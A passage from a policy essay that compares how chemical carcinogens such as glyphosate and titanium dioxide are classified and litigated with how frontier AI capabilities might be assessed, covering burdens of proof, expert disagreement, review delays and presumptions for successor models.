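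A safety case can also give false comfort. A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in 2006, killing 14 people, and an official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers are similarly tempted to assume that a model is safe, since they usually write the case after they have built the model and want to sell it.

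The best protection is a reviewer who can reject a company's case. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer normally decide whether the company's case is good enough. According to the policy, third parties should eventually make this judgement for all the leading developers. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside each company. These laws would turn a voluntary duty to produce evidence into a legal one, but they would change who bears the burden of persuasion only if an official could reject an inadequate case.

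### Proving a negative

The oldest objection to rule-out standards is that nobody can prove a negative. Even if a model fails every test for a dangerous capability, a more skilled tester might have elicited it. IARC's old category for agents that are probably not carcinogenic held only one agent, which supports the objection. A developer who had to prove a model harmless might never be able to release anything.

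This is a decisive objection to requiring certainty, but a regulator can ask for less. It could set an acceptable probability, such as the 5% in the example, and say in advance which tests would count and how hard the testers must try. The appeals court in the asbestos case made a related point when it said that Congress had not asked the EPA to reduce risk to zero.

A developer can also change what it tries to show. Since written tests can no longer rule out that a model would help with biological weapons, the developer may do better to accept that the model could be dangerous and argue that its safeguards work. This is still a negative claim, that nobody can get past the safeguards, but testers can attack a filter directly, many times and with few resources, without handling a real weapon. Testers' failure to get past the filter is better evidence than a model's failure on a test it may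 have recognised.

### The cost to research

A duty to persuade could also hold back useful research. Large companies can afford long trials and teams of lawyers, but a university group or a small company may give up. Scientists who need a model's help with vaccines or software security may have to wait for it, and the regulator may never learn what discoveries the delay prevented.

Chemical law partly addresses this problem through exemptions. REACH exempts small quantities for scientific research from registration and gives companies temporary exemptions for developing products. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes models built solely for scientific research. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and would let a developer cover a broad group of models with one analysis. A rule limited to the most capable models would not affect most researchers.

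Exemptions for research are riskier for AI than for chemicals. A gram of a new solvent in a laboratory can harm few people, but a developer may use its most capable model only for its own research. Someone could steal that model, or it could help build a more dangerous successor. An exemption should therefore depend on how capable the model is and how well the developer protects it, not only on whether the developer calls the work research.

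The objection is strongest against safeguards that block legitimate users. A regulator could reduce that harm by letting vetted scientists use a restricted model while the developer collects more evidence. The developer would still have to persuade the regulator before general release.

### Whether approval suits AI

The strictest way to assign the duty to persuade is to require approval before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit advanced AI poorly.

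An AI product is harder to define than a drug, because retraining and added tools can change a model, whereas a pill has a fixed composition. Its harms are also more uncertain, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, whereas drug trials can measure whether patients with a known disease get better or worse. The risks may also spread from one system or user to others. Many companies share responsibility for an AI product, including those that train, adapt and sell the model.

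The US EPA struggled to give documented answers on new chemicals within a few months, even though each chemical stayed the same throughout the review. An AI agency might finish reviewing a model after its successor had replaced it.

Carpenter and Ezell think that approval might become workable later, if governments learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better tests. In the meantime, a regulator could require approval for general access to one dangerous function, such as building exploits, rather than for a whole model. It could require a new decision only after a change that could affect that function. This would make the product easier to define and the harm easier to test, but it would not help with dangers that nobody had thought to list.

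Developers should have the duty to produce evidence in every case, because they have the models, the records and the money, and the regulator should be able to check their work. Who has the duty to persuade should depend on the safeguard. A developer that wants to avoid a cheap filter should have to show that the model doesn't need it, but the government should have to show why milder measures would not be enough if it wants to keep a model off the market for a long time. If a developer refuses to run or share a reasonable test, the regulator should be allowed to assume a bad result, since otherwise the developer could avoid safeguards by keeping the evidence weak.

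## When expert bodies disagree or a court strikes a classification down

Rules about the burden of proof determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but experts may disagree about whether the evidence is inconclusive. Public agencies have disagreed for more than ten years about whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. In 2025 the European Union's highest court struck down the cancer classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, because of a flaw in the experts' assessment. A body that classified AI capabilities would probably face both problems eventually.

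### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In 2015 an IARC working group classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). The working group found limited evidence of cancer in people, from studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence in animals. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA and causes oxidative stress.

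The EPA has concluded that glyphosate is "not likely" to cause cancer in people. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reached a similar conclusion in 2015. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, later decided that the evidence did not meet the criteria for any of the EU's cancer categories (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026, *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* for human studies).

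IARC and the EU often classify pesticides differently. In *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), who worked on the EU assessment, compared 53 pesticides that both bodies had assessed. The classifications were equivalent for about half. The EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11, so neither body was consistently stricter. Glyphosate is more useful to study than most of these cases because both sides have explained their reasons at length.

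### Different studies

Companies must give regulators animal studies before they can sell a pesticide, and most of the glyphosate studies were never published in full. IARC used them only where a regulator had published a summary, and the newest summary it relied on dated from 2004. According to Tarazona and colleagues, IARC based its animal finding on six company studies and one published study that had found no increase in tumours. The EU's assessors had the full company reports, including five more studies that they considered valid.

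The EPA cited this difference in 2019 when it called its own evaluation "more robust" than IARC's. Bayer, which now owns Roundup's maker, Monsanto, quotes the passage on its website. More data is usually better, but outsiders could not check most of the data. In the matching protocol for animal studies, Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues (2026) describe how hard it was even to list the studies. Agencies identified the same study in different ways, by author, laboratory, date or code, so the researchers had to match studies by details such as dose and rat strain. Some studies appeared in only one agency's review, and the agencies disagreed about which ones to include.

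The evidence on DNA damage differed even more. In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) attributes part of the disagreement to the tests each agency cited. FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*, a news report on this work, explains that the tests IARC cited generally pointed towards cancer and those the EPA cited did not. Regulators relied mostly on tests that companies had run, about 1% of which were positive, according to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*.

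This doesn't show which set was better. Companies follow standard laboratory rules that make results easier to compare, but they have a reason to prefer negative results, while academic journals have a reason to prefer positive ones. Published work may not be independent either. A journal has retracted an influential review of glyphosate's safety over ghostwriting.

### Different agents and exposures

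IARC treated glyphosate and the products that contain it as a single agent. EU regulators assess the pure ingredient, and then each product separately. The products also contain surfactants, which help the weedkiller stick to leaves and may help it pass through skin. Farmers use the products, and the makers don't disclose the full recipes, so studies of farmers can't show which ingredient caused an effect. IARC could be right about the products while the EU is right about the pure ingredient.

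The two agencies also considered different exposures. Benbrook found that the EPA focused on what the general public is likely to eat, while IARC also considered people who work with the weedkiller.

The popular explanation that IARC judged the hazard and the regulators judged the risk fits only part of the dispute. It fits the 2016 conclusion of a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency, which could not exclude cancer in mice at very high doses but thought a risk to people from their diet unlikely. EU cancer categories, however, also describe hazard alone, so the explanation doesn't account for the EU's conclusion. The EU also uses IARC's definition of "limited evidence" in humans.

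EFSA's experts reviewed the same human studies as IARC. The positive results came from some of the case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. The cohort evidence, which came from following a large group of people over time, did not confirm them. Most of EFSA's experts gave more weight to the cohort and called the overall evidence "very limited". Cohort studies avoid one serious bias because researchers record people's exposure before anyone falls ill, but case-control studies usually include more cases of an uncommon cancer. Experts can reasonably weigh these advantages differently, and neither scheme has a rule for weighing them.

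The main cohort, the Agricultural Health Study, covers nearly 90,000 people in Iowa and North Carolina. Zimmer's *Long-term Study Finds That the Pesticide Glyphosate Does Not Cause Cancer* reports that a later analysis of the cohort's data again found no conclusive link between glyphosate and cancer.

### Different ways of counting tumours

Two agencies could reach different conclusions even from the same animal study, depending on which statistical test they used. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and find 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours (invented numbers). A pairwise test compares the high-dose group with the untreated group. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least this large about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% cut-off. A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours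 become more common as the dose rises. Chance would produce a trend this strong only about 2% of the time, so the result counts as a finding under this test.

IARC gave weight to statistically significant trends. EFSA accepted that some trends were significant but discounted them, partly because the pairwise tests were not significant, the results differed between studies, and the increases appeared only at very high doses.

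Researchers can also compare the treated animals with untreated animals from earlier experiments. This is important for tumours that are common anyway. About 15% of untreated females in one widely used strain of mouse develop lymphoma, so seven or eight cases in a group of 50 would be normal.

Two reviews of animal studies on glyphosate show how much results can differ. Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, reviewed 14 rodent studies and saw no cause for concern. One author worked for Monsanto. Portier (2020), in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, reanalysed 13 studies and reported 37 significant tumour findings.

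The 37 positive results are hard to interpret without knowing how many tests could have been positive. If each of the 13 studies covered both sexes and 20 types of tumour, there would be 520 tests, and chance alone would produce an average of 26 positive results at the 5% cut-off. The actual average would be lower because some tumours are too rare to reach the cut-off. The evidence would be more convincing if the same tumour appeared in several similar studies, which is why Portier also pooled the data.

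### The analyses of November 2026

In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's decision that glyphosate was safe to use, because the agency had not adequately considered the risk to people and endangered species, according to Food Safety Magazine. The EPA withdrew the decision but said its scientific findings "remain the same" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, 2022). It planned to finish a new risk assessment in late 2026, and in an August notice it asked the public for complete studies with their underlying data (EPA, 2026).

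Meanwhile, the Department of Health and Human Services had asked the NIEHS, the environmental health institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to look at the evidence. The institute received the request in late 2025. Its researchers reviewed existing studies and did no new experiments. In November 2026, they posted three papers before peer review: one on animals, one on people and a summary.

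The newest animal evidence was a large rat study from 2025. George Mason University announced that the study had found several types of cancer at "low doses", while the newsletter writer Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, says that the increases came mostly at extremely high doses. Both descriptions make some sense. Most of the cancers appeared at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which is low for a rat study, since many earlier ones went up to about 1,000 milligrams. But a 75-kilogram adult would have to take in 3.75 grams of glyphosate every day to match it.

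The NIH researchers concluded that glyphosate was associated with cancer in animal studies whose results are relevant to people. They also found a positive association with blood and lymph cancers in the human studies, but because the types of lymphoma differed between studies, they wrote that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out". In the summary, they wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

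Both sides took the NIH reviews as support. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said in its press release *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) that the findings mirror IARC's. Cynthia Curl, a public health professor at Boise State University, thought they showed sufficient evidence in animals and "probable evidence in humans", according to *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by Inland News Today. Health Nerd replied that the two studies the NIH researchers rated highest showed no association with lymphoma, and that the reviews' conclusions basically matched the EPA's. The EPA said only that it would evaluate the work as it does every study.

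The researchers could have prevented some of this confusion by formally grading each stream of evidence, as their protocols originally required. They later dropped the grades and decided to write journal articles instead, so readers had to supply their own grades. Their wording on human studies closely matches IARC's definition of limited evidence, which is an association that chance might explain. Combined with sufficient evidence in animals, that would put glyphosate in Group 2A again. On the EPA's scale, it would fit "suggestive evidence" better than "not likely". Health Nerd is right that the human evidence is weak, but the grade "limited" already allows for that. The point about how much glyphosate people would have to swallow concerns risk.

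Politics also affected how people received the reviews. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary whose department requested them, had campaigned against glyphosate for years. A summary in SEJ's *RFK Jr. Ally Says New Glyphosate Study 'Backs EPA Into A Corner'* (2026) describes him and an ally as trying to force the EPA to regulate a pesticide that the president has protected. The reviews could still be right even though an interested official requested them. The researchers had written down their methods by April, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing methods to suit the result, although dropping the grades makes that suspicion harder to rule out.

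### How titanium dioxide lost its classification

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it in Category 1B, as presumed to cause cancer in people who inhale it. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee recommended the weaker Category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The European Commission adopted that category in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

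Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. On 23 November 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the classification. France and the Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 1 August 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

The decisive error concerned the Heinrich study, an experiment the experts had relied on, in which rats that breathed titanium dioxide dust developed lung tumours. Cells in the lungs normally clear away inhaled particles. If an animal inhales too much of almost any fine dust, these cells can't keep up and the lungs become inflamed, which may cause tumours. The experts therefore had to check whether the rats' lungs had been so overloaded that the study was unreliable.

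They used a method called the Morrow calculation, which depends on how much space the particles take up in the lung:

volume = mass ÷ density.

The experts used a standard density for titanium dioxide particles. But very fine particles clump together, and the clumps contain gaps, so they are less dense than the solid material. As an invented example, 10 milligrams of particles with a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre take up 2.5 cubic millimetres. If clumping halves the density, they take up 5 cubic millimetres. Ignoring clumping can therefore make the overload look smaller, and the study more reliable, than they were. The Court found that the experts failed to consider "all the relevant factors" when they calculated the overload (quoted in Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*).

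The Court of Justice also criticised the lower court, the General Court, for deciding for itself whether the experts' density figure was appropriate, given the clumping. It held that this question needed a scientific assessment and was not one for judges. So a court may annul a classification because the experts overlooked a relevant factor, but it may not replace their figure with its own.

The consumer campaign group foodwatch called the judgment contradictory because the Court said the lower court had gone too far but still upheld the result. The Advocate General, an adviser to the Court, had recommended in February 2025 that the Court restore the classification. Bailleux, a legal scholar, argues that the Court's distinctions show that it is reluctant to carry out a genuine review for obvious scientific errors.

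The rule seems workable when the record shows the omission, since a judge can see whether the experts discussed clumping even if the judge doesn't know what density they should have used. It is less clear that the rule works in other cases, because judges have to understand some of the science to know that a factor is relevant, and a company's lawyers can nearly always name one more factor.

EU law also requires a substance to have the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The General Court had found that titanium dioxide did not meet this criterion either, but the Court of Justice said it did not need to examine that finding because the first error was enough to decide the case. It is therefore still unsettled whether a hazard is intrinsic if it depends on the size of the particles and how many of them build up in the lung.

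An AI developer could raise a similar argument. GPT-6 Astra built some of its exploits with the help of up to 64 other agents, and a lawyer might argue that the danger came from that arrangement and not from the model. A law could avoid the dispute by classifying the model with tools added.

The court did not find that titanium dioxide is safe. The EU still bans it as a food additive under a rule-out standard, because EFSA could not rule out that it damages DNA.

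### Handling studies and dissent

A panel on AI capabilities could avoid some of these disputes by publishing every study it used. Each study should have one permanent name and a record of the model version, tools and settings, so that nobody has to trace the studies as the NIH researchers did. Some results about weapons would be too dangerous to publish, so the panel could publish only the method and a grade for those, and let vetted outsiders read the rest.

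When a panel discounts a study, it should give the reason and say what the category would have been if the study had counted. The NIH researchers planned something similar for their animal review. They kept poorly described studies in and sorted them by quality to check whether the conclusion depended on them. A record like this would also show which disagreements matter, such as any dispute over the two lymphoma studies that decided atrazine's category. It could also help in court. If ECHA's experts had written down how clumping affected their calculation, the judges might not have found an omission.

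The panel should also record dissent. It helps readers to know that most of EFSA's experts found the human evidence on glyphosate very limited, but it would help more to know how many disagreed and why. IARC's rules allow a volume to describe alternative views. An AI panel could be required to describe them whenever a different reading of the evidence would change the category.

Companies would probably quote a published dissent to undermine the label, which is the main objection to publishing one. But they can do the same with any rival agency's conclusion, as the glyphosate dispute shows, and dissenting panel members at least have to answer the majority's reasons. The panel could publish the arguments without names, to protect members from harassment, as long as it discloses every member's financial interests.

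### Moving an agent up or down

IARC sometimes lowers a classification. In a volume published in 1999, it moved the sweetener saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3. Rats that ate large amounts of sodium saccharin had developed bladder tumours. Later research showed that the sweetener caused crystals to form in the rats' urine, which damaged the lining of the bladder and made its cells multiply. Human urine has a different composition, so the working group concluded that the mechanism does not operate in people. IARC. therefore lowered the classification even though nobody had shown that the rat studies were wrong.

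AI capabilities would need rules for a wider range of events, because models and the tools around them change. The table gives examples.

| Event | What the panel does |
|---|---|
| A second team repeats a dangerous result that only the developer had seen | Regrades the stream, and raises the category if the combination rule gives a higher one |
| Someone finds that test answers were in the training data | Regrades the stream without that test, and lowers the category if nothing else supports it |
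| The developer retrains the model to remove an ability | Treats it as a new version, which keeps the old category until independent testers have tried to bring the ability back |
| Freely available tools catch up with the model | Lowers the category for uplift, but not for what the model can do by itself |
| A court annuls the category | Suspends the duties that depend on it, marks the entry as under review, and sets a date for a new assessment |

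The panel should use the same combination rule to lower a category as to raise it. If lowering one took much stronger evidence, labels would only go up, and developers would fight the first classification harder. A regulator worried about mistakes could instead keep the safeguards in place for a few months after the panel lowers a category, in case another team finds the ability again.

The last row fills a gap in both chemical cases. After the American ruling on glyphosate, the EPA's decision was no longer in force, but its finding still stood. After the European ruling on titanium dioxide, the classification no longer applied, although no court had found the pigment harmless. In both cases, members of the public could not easily tell what the current state of the evidence was.

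### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

Outsiders disputing an AI classification in 2026 would usually have far less evidence to work with. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model had crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that it had not. In September 2026, a group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence for that conclusion.

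The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, and they didn't dispute Anthropic's existing practice of treating it as over the lower one, CB-1. They objected to how the company had reached its conclusion.

Most of the evidence came from experts who worked with the model and judged its strategic advice, its ideas and how well it indicated the limits of its knowledge. Some of these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had thought the model fell short, that would be weak evidence of what other experts would think. If 63% of qualified experts thought the model did not fall short, three chosen at random would still all think it did about 5% of the time (0.37³). If ten experts had all thought it fell short, the same calculation would give 26% instead of 63%.

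The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. Human participants had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a limit of one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. That many tokens cost about $50 at the list price of a related model, while the reviewers estimated that a scientist with suitable skills earns $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so the score may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do.

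Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, and the reviewers admitted that they could not be certain the budget was a problem without more information. But they could see that it mattered, and as with the density of titanium dioxide, an outsider can reasonably ask the assessor to take a factor into account without claiming to know the correct figure. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or explain why the existing budget was enough.

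The reviewers could not check the evidence that Anthropic had kept private. Anthropic had given outside testers a nearly final version of the model to test for some other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but it had disclosed no outside test of chemical and biological abilities and no independent review of the private evidence. The reviewers found this highly concerning, because so much of the finding rested on expert judgement and Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment. Their agreement therefore supports the finding less than it seems to. IARC had regulators' summaries of the confidential glyphosate studies, while these reviewers had only what Anthropic chose to publish.

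They asked Anthropic to use more experts and to work with outsiders on new automated tests of the steps that are hardest for someone trying to build a weapon. As far as they knew, the company had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since 28 May. They also warned that slow exercises with human experts may become impractical as models improve and there is less time for testing before release.

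Most importantly, they asked for an independent assessor who could see all the private data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports, so this is practical and need not reveal dangerous details. The contract should also let the assessor publish a disagreement, with reasons, before the model is released. Otherwise the public would hear from the assessor only when it agreed with the company.

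## How slow classification has been, and how to act in the meantime

An independent assessment of an AI model does little good if it arrives after the developer has replaced the model. Chemical agencies have often taken years to assess a single substance, and government auditors have measured some of the delays.

### The delays in chemicals

The longest record comes from the EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which began in 1985. An IRIS assessment describes how strong the evidence is that a chemical causes cancer, and usually estimates how much of it people can take in without appreciable risk. In 2009 the EPA set a target of 23 months for an assessment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then looked at the 20 assessments the EPA finished between May 2009 and September 2011. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2011) reports that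 they took seven and a half years on average. The quickest, for urea, took three and a half years, and the slowest, for the solvent trichloroethylene (TCE), took almost 14.

All 20 had begun before the EPA set its target, so the average doesn't test the new process. It also leaves out unfinished assessments, such as the one for dioxin, which had been running for 17 years by 2007.

The programme finished 52 assessments in fiscal years 2002 to 2011, or about five a year. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2008) cites EPA data suggesting that 287 of the roughly 540 assessments in the database might be out of date. At five a year, redoing them would take more than 55 years, and about 700 new chemicals were coming onto the market every year. Later, between December 2018 and August 2020, no assessment advanced to its next stage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Unjustifiably Delays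 Release of Toxic Chemical Assessments*. The programme has since lost most of its scientists, according to Gizmodo's *House Rep Demands Answers About Delayed EPA Report on Toxic Forever Chemical*.

Under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the EPA has three years to evaluate the risk from a chemical already on the market, with a possible six-month extension. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within a year and finalize it within two.

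The EPA began its first ten chemical evaluations in December 2016. One was on time and the other nine were two to seven months late, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The rules took much longer, and only five of the ten chemicals had a final rule by the end of June 2026, judging by Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. One of those five rules, for asbestos, covered only one type of asbestos.

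The next 20 evaluations began in December 2019, and the EPA missed the June 2023 deadline for all of them. It finished the first in September 2024 and had completed ten by May 2026. A court order required the other ten by 31 December 2026, but Bergeson (2026) reports in *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* that two of those reached draft stage only in late August and early September. The EPA's IRIS program had finished an earlier assessment of one of these solvents, trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, in 2010. That assessment took six years and eight months, although the EPA ranked it among the simplest cases. The new evaluation took just as long to reach draft stage.

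GAO found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit for new chemicals in less than a tenth of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. In 2021, 71% of reviews took more than 180 days.

In the EU, the titanium dioxide case took three years from the French proposal to the Commission's decision, and six more before the Court of Justice ended the lawsuits. A contested case like this is probably slower than most.

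IARC's panels meet about a year after IARC announces an agent, which is fast by comparison, but an agent can wait decades to be reviewed. In autumn 2025, IARC evaluated pesticides for the first time in ten years and atrazine for the first time in 27 years. It scheduled seven agents for 2026. At that rate, it would need about 150 years to re-review the 1,061 agents it has already classified.

### What caused the delays

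Some of the delay came from missing data. The EPA held back some IRIS assessments to wait for new studies, and in 2008 it planned to let other federal agencies suspend assessments while they did research. GAO called this inefficient and suggested that the EPA announce its plans further ahead, so that researchers could finish the relevant studies before an assessment began.

Missing data would usually delay an AI panel less, because a standard cancer study in rats lasts about two years, while testers can run most capability tests in days or weeks. Trials with people would still be slow, so GAO's suggestion applies to them. A panel could announce a year ahead which capabilities it will assess, even if it can't yet name the models.

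One delay often led to another. While an assessment waited, new research could make the finished parts out of date, and GAO found that a single delay sometimes forced the EPA to redo almost the whole assessment. This problem would be worse for AI, because evidence about a model can lose much of its value within months.

Reviews also took a large share of the time. The EPA's 23-month plan allowed 345 days for writing a draft and another 345 for reviews, revisions and publication. Even if the EPA had written every draft instantly, the process would have taken almost a year. The stages from internal review to outside peer review and revision took about 458 days for the simplest chemicals, though the plan allowed 270. Before 2009 the White House budget office also ran reviews by other federal agencies, and most of these reviews added at least six months.

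Software can speed up the reading. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* of March 2019 describes an IRIS assessment in which contractors spent over 200 hours screening 1,200 studies by hand. With machine-learning tools, EPA staff screened almost 5,500 articles in about 30 hours, roughly 30 times as fast. But the reviewers still had to meet and agree. An AI panel would also need outside review, and some of its reviewers would need security clearance.

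The EPA worked faster when it asked narrower questions. Three IRIS assessments that covered only what a particular office needed took four, seven and nine months. One was an update and another a correction, so those two were easier than a full assessment. Even so, the three assessments are a good reason for an AI panel to classify one capability at a time instead of all of a model's capabilities at once.

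The EPA mostly blames a staff shortage. Having to decide on every new chemical, instead of about one in five, increased its work about fivefold, according to its inspector general's report, quoted in Mondaq's *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*. GAO also blamed poor planning. For example, Congress had let the EPA's chemical office hire up to 25 specialists outside the normal civil service rules, but the office hired none that way in the first year. In a later report, GAO blamed the lack of a standard review process for new chemicals, according to Borst's *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (2025). An AI agency would probably find hiring even harder, because it would compete for staff with companies that pay much more.

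Lawsuits have also caused delays. Methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, was the only one of the first ten chemicals that the EPA evaluated on time, in June 2020. The EPA issued a rule in 2024, but in September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down both the rule and the finding of risk behind it (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The EPA had to reconsider the chemical almost ten years after starting work on it.

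But lawsuits can also speed an agency up. After environmental groups sued the EPA over missed deadlines, it agreed to court-enforceable ones, according to E&E News' *EPA rushes to finish 6 chemical reviews by year’s end*. It then finished six evaluations in December 2025. AI developers, however, can afford to sue, and they might benefit from the delay even if they lost, because by then they would be selling a newer model.

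The last cause is the habit of assessing one substance at a time. About 42,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States. If the EPA evaluated 20 at a time and took three and a half years over each batch, it would need more than 7,000 years to evaluate them all, although most would not need a full evaluation. There are far fewer frontier models, so the wait would be shorter, but a model may still have a successor before its assessment begins.

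### How many models fit into one assessment

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with gaps of about ten weeks. Anthropic moved at a similar pace, with Claude Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 by November.

Seven and a half years is about 391 weeks, so the number of OpenAI releases during an average IRIS assessment would be

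391 ÷ 10 ≈ 39.

This count includes small updates as well as large ones. A stricter count would include only changes in the whole version number, such as the step from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra 13 months later.

| Process | Time | Releases, at one every 10 weeks | Whole-number generations, at one every 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, from announcement to meeting | 1 year | 5 | 1 |
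| IRIS target | 23 months | 10 | 2 |
| Legal limit for a TSCA evaluation | 3.5 years | 18 | 3 |
| Fastest of the EPA's second batch under TSCA | 4 years 9 months | 25 | 4 |
| IRIS average | 7.5 years | 39 | 7 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the EPA, which also had to estimate safe doses or actual exposure, while an AI panel would only assign a category. But even IARC's timetable would be too slow, since a single release can change a category. For example, GPT-6 Astra got through the Zero Energy network that GPT-5.6 Sol never could, though their releases were only ten weeks apart.

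The pace of releases may slow, since Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. Even if the gap between releases doubled to 20 weeks, about 20 models would still appear during an average IRIS assessment.

### Classifying groups

A panel could save time by classifying similar agents together, as IARC's class route partly allows. IRIS often worked on them separately. In December 2018, 5 of the 13 assessments on its list each covered a different chemical in the PFAS family, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals that includes PFOA.

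Grouping doesn't guarantee speed. The EPA evaluated five phthalates in parallel, with a combined analysis of their effects, and still took six years. The members of a group can also differ. The EPA found an unreasonable risk to aquatic life from four of the five phthalates, according to Alston & Bird's *EPA Risk Evaluations Offer Clues for Next Direction for TSCA* (2026), so extending that finding to the whole group would have been wrong about the fifth.

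An obvious group for AI is the models a developer builds from the same base model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already says the company will probably analyse similar models together and will justify each grouping. The burden would fall mostly on small, cheap versions that lack the dangerous ability. A developer could be allowed to remove one of these from the group by testing it.

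### Presuming that a successor is as dangerous

A panel could also decide that each new model inherits its predecessor's category until tests show otherwise. Suppose a review takes six months and a developer releases a model every ten weeks. By the time the panel had classified one model, two newer ones would be out, so without this rule the newest model would never have a category.

The illustrative rule for combining evidence is slightly weaker than this, because it puts an untested successor to a "known" model in "probable". That label describes the evidence fairly, but if the duties followed it, they would become lighter with every release, and a developer could keep its newest model in the lower category by releasing often. It would be better for the successor to keep its predecessor's duties until someone has tested it.

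The presumption will sometimes be wrong. If one successor in ten had lost the dangerous ability, the presumption would waste $50 million, the cost of a content filter in the earlier example, for every ten models. Without the presumption, the nine dangerous models would go unfiltered until they were reviewed.

A presumption can't account for a new ability, though. It would have put GPT-6 Astra in the same category as GPT-5.6 Sol for attacking networks, which would have been too low. So developers would still need to run a short set of tests before each release. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, but the company decides what counts as significant.

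### Regrettable substitution

Classifying agents one at a time can encourage regrettable substitution. A manufacturer replaces a listed chemical with a similar one that isn't on the list, often because nobody has studied it, and the replacement turns out to be harmful too. For example, manufacturers replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS, and animal studies later linked GenX to liver damage.

An AI developer could do the same by withdrawing a classified model and releasing a lightly retrained version under a new name. The presumption about successors would prevent this if the category followed the base model rather than the name.

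Users can also switch to another company's model, which that presumption would not cover. The company that OpenAI's agents attacked turned to a Chinese model, and an attacker could do the same. A panel could give the same provisional category to any company's model that matches a classified one on an agreed set of tests. But it could not recall an open-weight model or make a foreign developer comply.

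Slow reviews can cause the opposite problem by keeping a more dangerous product in use. GAO notes that new chemicals are sometimes safer than the ones they replace. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing requests for prohibited cyber help. If a regulator had held Astra back, people would have kept using a model that was easier to misuse, though also less capable.

### Provisional categories that expire

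A provisional category would let a panel act on early evidence, and an expiry date would require it to review the classification. It is harder to decide what should happen if the panel misses that date. The EPA met the deadline for only one of its first 30 evaluations under the amended law. If those chemicals had had provisional labels that expired at the deadline, 29 would have lost them because the EPA was late.

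Similarly, the EPA withdrew its IRIS cancer assessment of TCE in 1989 after peer reviewers questioned it, and did not publish a new one until 2011. For those 22 years, regulators had no current IRIS cancer assessment for the organic contaminant most often reported in American groundwater.

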